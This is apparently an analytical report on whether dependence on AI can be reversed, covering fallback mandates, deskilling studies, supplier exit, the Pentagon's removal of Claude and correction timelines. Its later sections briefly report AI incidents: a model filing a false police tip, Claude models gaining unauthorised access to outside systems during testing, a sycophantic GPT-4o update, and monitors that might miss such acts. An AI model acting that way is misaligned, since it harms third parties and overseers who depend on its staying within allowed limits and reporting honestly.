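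Julia Beaver and colleagues at the FDA reviewed the 93 accelerated approvals for cancer treatments up to May 2017 in *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (2018). Companies had confirmed a benefit for 55 per cent, after a median of 3.4 years, and had not yet completed the trials for 40 per cent. The other 5 per cent had been withdrawn. Many of the drugs worked, so the low rate of withdrawal is not in itself a failure. The unfinished trials are more worrying, because doctors were prescribing those drugs before their benefit had been confirmed.

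Even a failed trial does not always lead to a quick withdrawal. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in February 2008. It proposed withdrawing that approval in December 2010, after further trials had disappointing results, and withdrew it in November 2011. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, which became final only in April 2023.

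Patients can usually stop taking a drug far more easily than an agency can rebuild a department, so these delays came mostly from missing evidence and disputes over authority. An AI company or a government department could cause similar delays by putting off a study or appealing an order. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing that approval. An AI regulator could similarly bar an agency from expanding a system until the study whose results might end the rollout has begun.

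## Whether organisations can still work without AI: fallback mandates and exit rules

When a regulator orders an agency to switch off an AI system, the agency still has to do the work the next day. Another supplier's system may be enough if the agency depends only on one supplier, but an agency that depends on AI as such needs people who can do the task themselves. For example, an agency with three AI suppliers and no claims staff can drop any of the three but cannot stop using AI. Option-preserving rules, such as a duty to have a second supplier, mostly address dependence on one company. A fallback mandate addresses dependence on AI by requiring the agency to keep a working way of doing the task without the AI system.

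### What a fallback needs and who pays for it

Suppose AI lets 40 people at a benefits agency decide the claims that used to take 100. If the system fails, those 40 can decide at most 40 per cent of each day's claims by hand, and only if they still remember how. After ten working days, the agency has a backlog of at least six days' claims. If the restored system can handle a fifth more than the normal load, clearing the backlog takes at least another 30 working days.

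The agency can cope with this if it has decided in advance which claims come first. For example, if 30 per cent come from people with no other income, the 40 staff can keep up with those. A fallback mandate therefore has to specify a minimum service and how long the agency must be able to provide it. A plan that works for ten days may be useless for leaving AI permanently, because the agency would then have to find the other 60 people.

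The staff also need procedures that match current benefit rules, records they can read without the AI system, and enough desks and supervisors. Agencies may lose these without noticing. Hila uses Langdon Winner's term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their goals to suit the technology they have. An agency might similarly redesign its forms until only the AI system can process them quickly. A drill would reveal this problem, which might not show up in a written plan.

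Practising work without AI reduces output more as the AI improves. If a caseworker decides ten claims a day with AI and five without, one practice day a week reduces the weekly total from 50 to 45, or by 10 per cent. If better AI lets the caseworker decide 50 a day, the practice day reduces the total from 250 to 205, or by 18 per cent. Managers therefore have the strongest reason to cancel practice when staff do the least of the work themselves.

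A company that pays for staff it rarely needs may lose business to a rival that does not, so a voluntary staff reserve is unlikely to last in a competitive market. A mandate on the whole sector removes that disadvantage, although customers will probably pay for it through higher prices. The legislature has to fund reserves for public agencies. Several agencies could save money by sharing one, but it would be too small if they all used the same model and it failed everywhere at once.

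### Existing mandates and how regulators test them

AI policy contains few real fallback mandates. In 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. The office's 2025 replacement guidance kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the opt-out. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can override or stop it, but it doesn't require the organisation to keep enough trained people to do the work afterwards.

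Older industries have stricter rules:

| Field | What organisations must have | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| North American power grids | A backup for a lost control centre | Every year, for at least two continuous hours |
| EU finance | Continuity plans for computer systems, and exit plans for critical outside services | Continuity plans at least once a year, exit plans periodically |
| US airlines | Pilots trained to fly certain manoeuvres by hand | In simulators, at regular intervals |

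The grid and finance tests mostly show that a backup computer system works. A bank can pass its test by moving its fraud detection to another data centre, without anyone checking a payment by hand. Aviation is the closest precedent for AI because pilots practise flying the plane themselves.

Even in aviation, the advice on everyday practice is weaker than the training rules. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), a paper that models skill loss mathematically, cites two non-binding alerts in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends more manual flying when the workload is low. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA lacked an adequate process for assessing pilots' manual flying skills.

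Drills also have to cover the skills that staff leave to automation. Park and colleagues describe research in which pilots' hand movements held up well, but the mental skills they had left to automation got worse. A drill at a benefits agency could miss a similar decline if it checked only whether staff can fill in the forms, and not whether they can judge a difficult claim.

A manual fallback can work in a real emergency. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The electricity companies restored it within about six hours by sending crews to substations to close the breakers manually. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. But the crews had to replace the automated system only briefly, and switching breakers takes far fewer people than deciding every benefit claim by hand.

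### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021.

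Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after, when the AI was on some days and off on others. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
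|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. After AI was introduced, doctors did better with it than without it, but no better than they had before it arrived. A hospital that compared only results with and without AI after its introduction would conclude that AI was helping, and might not notice that its doctors had got worse without it.

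However, the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors who used AI with doctors who did not, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

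The Polish study also doesn't show how the doctors would have done if the centres had removed the AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the study measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

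| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first phase and the last. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but the study found no clear evidence that they learned from it. Their higher figure in the last phase largely disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did far fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

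For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in the Polish study was 0.69. The Norwegian result is consistent with a modest lasting loss, but probably not one as large as the Polish study found, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable help from AI, so they may never have relied on it.

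Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' skill may decline while they use AI and recover after it is removed. Their trial did not test doctors without AI during the middle phase, so it cannot show whether their skill declined and recovered or never declined. It also had no control group, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Other evidence is mixed. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

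How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. According to Park and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than others in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such decline. An agency could similarly have caseworkers reach their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that they practise every day without a separate drill.

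### The enrichment paradox

Even if most losses are small and temporary, a skill could collapse once people delegate enough of the work. Park and colleagues model this possibility with *H* for human skill, *D* for the share of work that people delegate to AI, and *K* for the AI's capability, each between 0 and 1. Skill changes according to this equation:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

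The first term is learning and the second is forgetting. People learn only from the share of work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little. People forget faster the more they delegate.

A second equation describes delegation:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

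People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and when others around them delegate. The two equations can therefore create a feedback loop in which people who delegate become less skilled, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more.

In simulations of 100 people, average skill stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80. It then falls steeply:

| AI capability | Average human skill in the long run |
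|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, because a better tool leaves people much less capable. They put the threshold at about 0.85 and estimate, from test scores relative to human experts, that GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. They add that such scores may overstate how well AI does real work.

Park and colleagues' most worrying result for reversibility is that skill returns very slowly after AI is gone. In their first equation, with no delegation, skill takes about 4.6/*α* units of time to rise from 0 to 0.5, but only 0.8/*α* to rise from 0.3 to 0.5. They fitted *α* = 0.013 to school mathematics scores in 15 countries. If that is a yearly rate, recovery takes about 350 years from zero and about 64 from 0.3. This is how the model can support their claim that a society would need centuries to recover from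 a decade of delegation.

That result depends heavily on the assumed factor *H* + *ε*, which makes people with no skill learn about a hundredth as fast as they otherwise would. If beginners could learn at full speed from manuals or outside teachers, the factor would be 1, and recovery from zero would take 0.7/*α*, or about 53 years at the same rate. That is still far longer than a caseworker would need to retrain on a course. The rate was fitted to changes in whole countries' test scores, so it is weak evidence of how quickly an agency could retrain its staff.

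The assumption is more plausible for a whole profession, because beginners need skilled people to teach them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015. It could draw on the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' model, raising *ε* from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 78 units to 28. Keeping a few good training centres open may therefore do more for reversibility than keeping a little skill in every office.

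Park and colleagues also simulate a rule that people do a fixed share of tasks without AI. At an AI capability of 0.90, a 20 per cent share leaves average skill 92 per cent higher than without the rule, but that is only a rise from 0.16 to 0.31. People have to do 40 per cent of the work without AI to get above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the level of resilience, so a weekly practice day would be far from enough if the model were right.

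Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the near-permanent loss or the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. They estimated the rate in each of four fields from a single result, and one of those results came from the Polish study. The Norwegian trial doesn't refute their model, because the model also predicts a recovery when people have lost only a little skill.

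### Falling enrolment in computing

An organisation that wants to replace AI with people also needs people to hire. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Over two years, enrolment in the field fell by 18 per cent among undergraduates and 27 per cent among graduate students, while overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly.

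This could be an early case of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop learning a skill because they expect AI to take it over. Press coverage linked the fall to AI and to the loss of entry-level coding jobs. But students may simply be responding to a weak job market after years of rapid growth in the field. Student interest in computing also fell sharply after the dot-com crash of 2000 and later recovered. Some students may have moved to AI or data science degrees that universities count separately. Changes in visa policy may also explain part of the fall in graduate enrolment, which depends heavily on foreign students. The enrolment totals can't separate these causes.

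A fall in enrolment also shrinks a workforce slowly. If careers last 40 years and the number of graduates falls permanently by 18 per cent, the workforce is only about 4.5 per cent smaller after ten years. The damage may come sooner in work that depends on recent graduates, or if employers also stop training their existing staff. Universities could still reverse the fall if they haven't closed departments and lost their teaching staff.

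### Rules for leaving a supplier

Several kinds of rule make it easier to change supplier:

- Portability rules let customers take their data with them in a usable form. Under the EU's Data Act, cloud customers can leave with at most two months' notice, and providers may not charge for switching from January 2027.
- A second supplier can take over quickly if it already handles some of the work.
- Exit plans list the steps, costs and people needed to move. The EU requires them from financial firms that use outside computing services for critical functions.
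- Break clauses let a customer end a contract early at a price agreed in advance.

To switch AI suppliers, an agency needs not only its data but also its instructions to the model, its links to other software and a set of past cases for testing the replacement. Using two suppliers may give less protection than it seems to if both rent computing from the same cloud company or build on the same underlying model.

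These rules can make it considerably easier for a customer to switch to another AI system. They do little for a customer that wants to stop using AI, although a break clause may let it stop paying for the system early.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US government tested how quickly a large organisation can drop an AI supplier it relies on. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September.

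Claude was by then part of the military's main intelligence systems. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems were not plug-and-play and that removal would be painful, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. President Trump also ordered other federal agencies to phase out Claude within about six months.

On 10 September, just after the deadline, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael said about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said work on Maven, an intelligence platform run by the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. By 12 October the Pentagon had confirmed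 that it no longer used Anthropic's products. The removal had taken roughly seven months, about a month longer than ordered.

Palantir's chief technology officer said the Pentagon's switch from Anthropic's models had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael said users preferred the new models. Both had an interest in describing the switch as a success, and neither said what it cost.

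In August a California judge ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under another law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Most of the work had moved by then, so a ruling for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the switch.

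The case is good evidence that even deep dependence on one AI supplier can be reversed within months. But the Pentagon had unusual advantages. Its leaders wanted the change and could order staff to make it, and OpenAI and xAI were ready to supply replacements. A small agency with one technician and a fixed budget might take much longer. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, and the Pentagon now uses several.

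The Pentagon also did not become less dependent on AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before submitting it. The Pentagon kept using Claude until other models could take over, so nobody learned whether analysts could have done the work without AI.

Anthropic's contract terms had limited how the government could use AI, and the government escaped those limits by changing supplier. The Pentagon thinks the law, not a private company, should set such limits. Whoever should set them, rules that make it easy to leave a supplier also make it easier to leave one whose restrictions protect other people.

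### Chinese open-weight models

Two months later, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese AI models with published weights (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Their investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the chairs warned that removing the models would take several years and billions of dollars.

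The report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) is less definite. It uses "years" and "billions" to describe earlier Chinese technology, such as telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The foreword argues that AI is following the same pattern, but it says only that replacing the models themselves "can take months of work", which is closer to the Pentagon's experience.

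For a single company, an open-weight model is in some ways easier to replace than Huawei equipment, because the switch requires no work on cell towers. The company also holds its own copy, so the developer cannot withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Access to new versions is less certain. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

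The government has a harder task than any one company because people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Suppose each of 1,000 companies could replace a Chinese model in three months, but officials needed four years to find all the products that contained one. Removing them all would take more than four years, even though no company was locked in for long. The report therefore recommends finding out which models organisations are running. A register would be a reversibility safeguard that takes little work if companies start it now, since the origin of each model will be harder to reconstruct later.

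The chairs also want the United States to build its own competitive open models. This would give companies another supplier, but they would still use AI for customer service and coding. Neither the Pentagon's case nor the chairs' plan involves returning the work to people.

A second supplier may make it harder for an organisation to work without AI. In Park and colleagues' simulations, with an AI capability of 0.90, people end up with an average skill of 0.13 if their AI never fails and 0.35 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure forces them to practise. An agency that can switch at once to another model will have fewer interruptions. Unless it also schedules drills without any AI, its staff may go for years without doing the work themselves.

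## Whether correction can keep pace with lock-in, and what would show it

Both sides accept that dependence on AI can build up and that safeguards can slow it, but they disagree about speed. Critics of incremental governance expect dependence to become too hard to reverse before people can notice a harm, decide to end it and carry out the decision. Defenders expect people to do all three in time, at least if they prepare.

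### A comparison of speeds

If the cost of reversing an AI system doubles every 9 months, and correction takes 27 months from the start of the harm, the cost doubles three times. An agency would then pay eight times what it would have paid when the harm began.

Whether it should still pay depends on how much harm reversal would prevent. If reversal would have cost 3 units on the first day and prevents 24, the agency breaks even at 27 months. After that, it is better off living with the harm. In general, the time available is

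doubling time × log₂(harm prevented ÷ starting cost).

The formula helps compare safeguards. If the agency negotiates terms that halve the starting cost of exit to 1.5, it has 36 months instead of 27. If it instead keeps a shared pool of trained staff, so that the cost doubles only every 18 months, it has 54 months.

No real cost doubles forever. In the ten-office example, the reversal cost grows with the square of the number of automated offices and stops growing once every office is automated. Until then, if the number of automated offices doubles every 18 months, the reversal cost quadruples in that time, which means it doubles every nine months.

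### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

An Anthropic AI model's false tip to police is one of the few AI incidents with a precise timeline. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it to the police, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for clear breaches of those instructions might have missed the tip.

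Other incidents took months to come to light. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July after reviewing the records of more than 141,000 tests. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, so they depended on Anthropic to find the problem.

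The slowest stage differs from case to case:

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | About 3 days | Less than a day | About a day |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days to tell the police | The police had nothing to undo |
| Pentagon's removal of Claude | None, because the dispute was about contract terms | A few days | About 7 months |
| Makena, the drug for premature birth | About 8 years | About 4 years | Hardly any |

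Suppose the 27-month correction takes 18 months to notice the problem, 6 to decide what to do and 3 to carry it out. Halving the first stage saves 9 months, so the agency pays four times the original cost instead of eight, while halving the last saves only six weeks and cuts the cost by 11 per cent. An agency in this position should fund complaint handling and monitoring before it funds a faster way to switch the system off.

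The stages also affect each other. As an agency comes to depend more on AI, removing the AI takes longer, and more people have a reason to dispute the evidence against it.

It can also be unclear when a correction is complete. Anthropic cut off internet access in its internal tests, which stopped the behaviour there, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company was still modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. Regulation can move a harm without ending it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that companies may respond to a rule by shifting risky work to places with weaker monitoring. People would then have to notice the harm again.

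### How quickly organisations are adopting AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) traces the answers from September 2023 to late 2025, when the Bureau broadened the question from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function. The latest figure comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs's tracker, which *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes. The polling company Gallup surveys workers instead, and the figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

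| Measure in the United States | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI to produce goods and services | 3.7% (September 2023) | About 10% (late 2025) |
| Businesses using AI for any function | About 18% (November 2025) | 25.0% (December 2026) |
| Workers using AI at least a few times a year | 45% (third quarter of 2025) | 52% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Workers using AI daily | 10% (third quarter of 2025) | 15% (second quarter of 2026) |
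| Workers whose organisation has adopted AI | 41% (first quarter of 2026) | 47% (second quarter of 2026) |

According to the Census figures, business adoption doubled about every 18 months until late 2025. Since then, growth has slowed to a rate that would double adoption in a little over two years. If reversal cost grew with the square of adoption, it would now be doubling about every 13 months, and it would roughly quadruple during a correction that took 27 months.

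That calculation probably overstates the danger so far, because the surveys count a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has dismissed its claims staff. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms use AI, but the executives themselves use it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

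In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest were about evenly divided between increases and decreases. Early in 2026, Gallup found only limited evidence that AI had fundamentally changed how organisations work. Most firms that use AI therefore still seem to have the staff they would need to stop using it.

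Critics can reply that these figures miss the early signs of lock-in. A firm that trains fewer beginners can report the same total employment for years. Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023 leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. A national average also will not show lock-in that begins in a few occupations. Unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for technology workers generally, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use AI.

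The layoff figures don't show a steady acceleration either. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but for only 1,265 in October. Goldman had expected more and now calls the layoff wave delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by only 0.7 per cent over the next three years. If they are right, most firms could still go back to working without AI in 2029. But businesses have recently underestimated their own use of AI, which is 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier.

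### Slow adoption and fast capability gains

AI systems have improved much faster than organisations have adopted them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

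Slow adoption supports the case for safeguards because it gives people time to notice a harm before many organisations depend on the system that causes it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow however quickly AI methods improve. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite a study that found 40 per cent of American adults using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also argue that benchmarks overstate AI's effect on real work, because the easiest tasks to score are seldom the ones that matter most in a profession.

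Fast capability gains strengthen the critics' case. They make it more tempting to replace staff than to assist them. They also make evidence go out of date, because a hospital that tests a system for two years may end up with results for a model its supplier has already replaced. And some harms, like the false police tip, don't depend on adoption.

The gap between the two speeds could close suddenly. If AI becomes good enough to take over a job without anyone redesigning the work around it, organisations may no longer need the long reorganisation that slowed electrification. Investment also creates pressure for faster adoption. According to Lichtenberg, companies will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related capital in 2026, and they will want customers for what they have built.

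### The missing resistance

Arguments about gradual disempowerment mostly describe feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues include feedback in the other direction, in which people see what is happening, organise and slow it down. In his view, their scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technology.

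His examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects skilled professionals threatened by AI to be better placed to organise than those workers were. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. If one country keeps human staff in its public services, it could later help others retrain theirs, much as the US Merchant Marine Academy helped the Naval Academy bring back navigation by the stars.

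Jedlička's main proposal is the "social singularity", a point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out to be false because it alarmed enough people to prevent that outcome.

Even moderate resistance could matter a great deal. If it halved the rate at which reversal cost grows, the cost would double every 18 months instead of every 9. After 27 months it would be about 2.8 times its original level instead of eight times.

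However, the criticism identifies a gap in the argument without showing that resistance will succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt but, as Jedlička notes, they assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it. Their central claim is that people lose bargaining power as AI replaces their labour, so resistance has to come early. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, while the studios still needed them, and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. A strike would achieve much less once studios could produce scripts without writers.

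Some people will also resist the removal of AI. Jedlička describes how "AI-loyalists" could emerge among people who work for AI companies, depend on their services or have grown attached to an AI companion. He concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a government may entrench itself further by suppressing an uprising. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps before, but that doesn't guarantee they will escape one created by systems more intelligent than people.

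### Whether protest changed deployment in 2026

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

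The lawsuit is clear evidence of organised resistance, but it had not stopped development by early December. Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models less than three weeks after the nonprofits sued, but there is no evidence that the lawsuit prompted the pause.

Companies had already slowed down earlier in the year after their own models misbehaved. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some releases, giving some models to selected partners first and pausing some training, but that "neither is stopping". The government's order in June forced a faster change than any protest did. Protest may still have influenced these decisions by making companies and officials more worried about the next incident.

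The protest by ChatGPT customers worked fastest, getting GPT-4o restored within a day. They wanted to keep an AI model, so their success is better evidence of attachment to AI than of resistance to it.

Protesters who defended the EU's AI Act were less successful. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recount in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now objected when the Commission, reportedly under pressure from the Trump administration, proposed revising the Act. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser themselves favour revision. They reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI, though they admit that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited.

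A better test of protest would compare what organisations planned with what they did. Researchers could follow 50 planned AI systems that unions or residents opposed and 50 similar ones that nobody opposed, and count how many the organisations cancelled, restricted or postponed. If the opposed systems were introduced unchanged but a year later than the others, protest would have given other corrections more time to work but would not have corrected the systems itself.

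### How control of earlier technologies caught up

Edward Parson's history of technological risk, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, gives more reason to hope that correction can keep pace with lock-in. Parson argues that control requires knowledge of a risk as well as the legal, technical and political capacity to act on it. People who want to control a pollutant often fail in their first attempt or two. But as its use grows, the harm becomes harder to deny, and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Growth can therefore make correction easier, unlike in the ten offices, where it only makes it harder.

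Governments mostly repaired these technologies without giving them up. The United States kept burning coal, but Parson cites estimates that deaths caused by pollution from its coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, and attributes the fall to tighter controls. Similarly, if a benefits agency can fix a fault in its AI system for 5 units, it doesn't matter much that restoring human staff would cost 100.

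Many AI faults, such as biased decisions or weak security, can be repaired. Repair is much less promising when the harm is dependence on AI. If an agency has nobody left who can judge a difficult claim, or workers have lost the power to bargain, a better model will not solve the problem and may make it worse.

Parson also found that control takes longer when scientists discover a new way for something to cause harm, as chemists did in the 1970s when they found that chlorofluorocarbons, used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments then have to settle a scientific dispute while the affected industry defends its products. Control is also harder when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology has no clear boundaries, and both are true of AI. Regulators can also focus on the wrong risk. Mayer-Schönberger and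 Gasser describe how early railway authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers.

Uncertainty can bias decisions. Parson describes work by Donald Ludwig and colleagues on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish people can safely catch. Political pressure favours the optimistic estimates, so people catch too many. Officials who are unsure how much it would cost to stop using an AI system may face similar pressure to accept the lowest estimate.

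AI training may be easier to control than AI use. In the early 1970s, biologists paused some research that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. They knew little about the risk, but the field was small and depended on public funding. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, which makes a pause practical, although private money funds most of their work. Parson acknowledges that the biologists may have been lucky, because the absence of a disaster does not prove that they controlled the risk well.

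### Five tests

Neither the history of other technologies nor the current adoption figures can settle which process is faster for AI. The following tests could provide better evidence:

| Test | If lock-in outruns correction | If correction keeps pace | Data in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reversing the same system, estimated every year | Rises above the harm that reversal would prevent | Stays below that harm | The Pentagon changed supplier in about seven months but gave no cost | Estimates for one system at two dates, especially for a return to human staff |
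| Unannounced drills without AI | Staff decide fewer cases and make more mistakes each year | Staff maintain a minimum service | Studies of skill loss disagree, and most existing drills test backup computers | Unannounced drills in offices that rely on AI |
| Share of AI permissions that lapse | Almost none, even when reviewers find harm | Harmful ones lapse and the use stops | Records for other temporary laws are mixed | AI permissions with expiry dates, and the reasons for each lapse |
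| Correction time per incident | Grows as organisations depend more on AI | Stays within the time available | About 5 days for the GPT-4o update; 81 days before the police heard of the false tip | Start dates, and harms that nobody has noticed |
| Labour's share of income | Falls most where AI use is highest, and stays low | Stays steady, or recovers when governments act | 49.6% in the United States | A way to separate AI from other causes |

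The first and most direct test is for an outside auditor to estimate each year what it would cost to return one agency's service to human staff, and to check the estimate by returning one office. If the cost rose from 20 units to 40 while the harm that reversal would prevent stayed at 30, reversal would no longer be worthwhile. Researchers could get an earlier answer by comparing agencies that started using AI at different times, though early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

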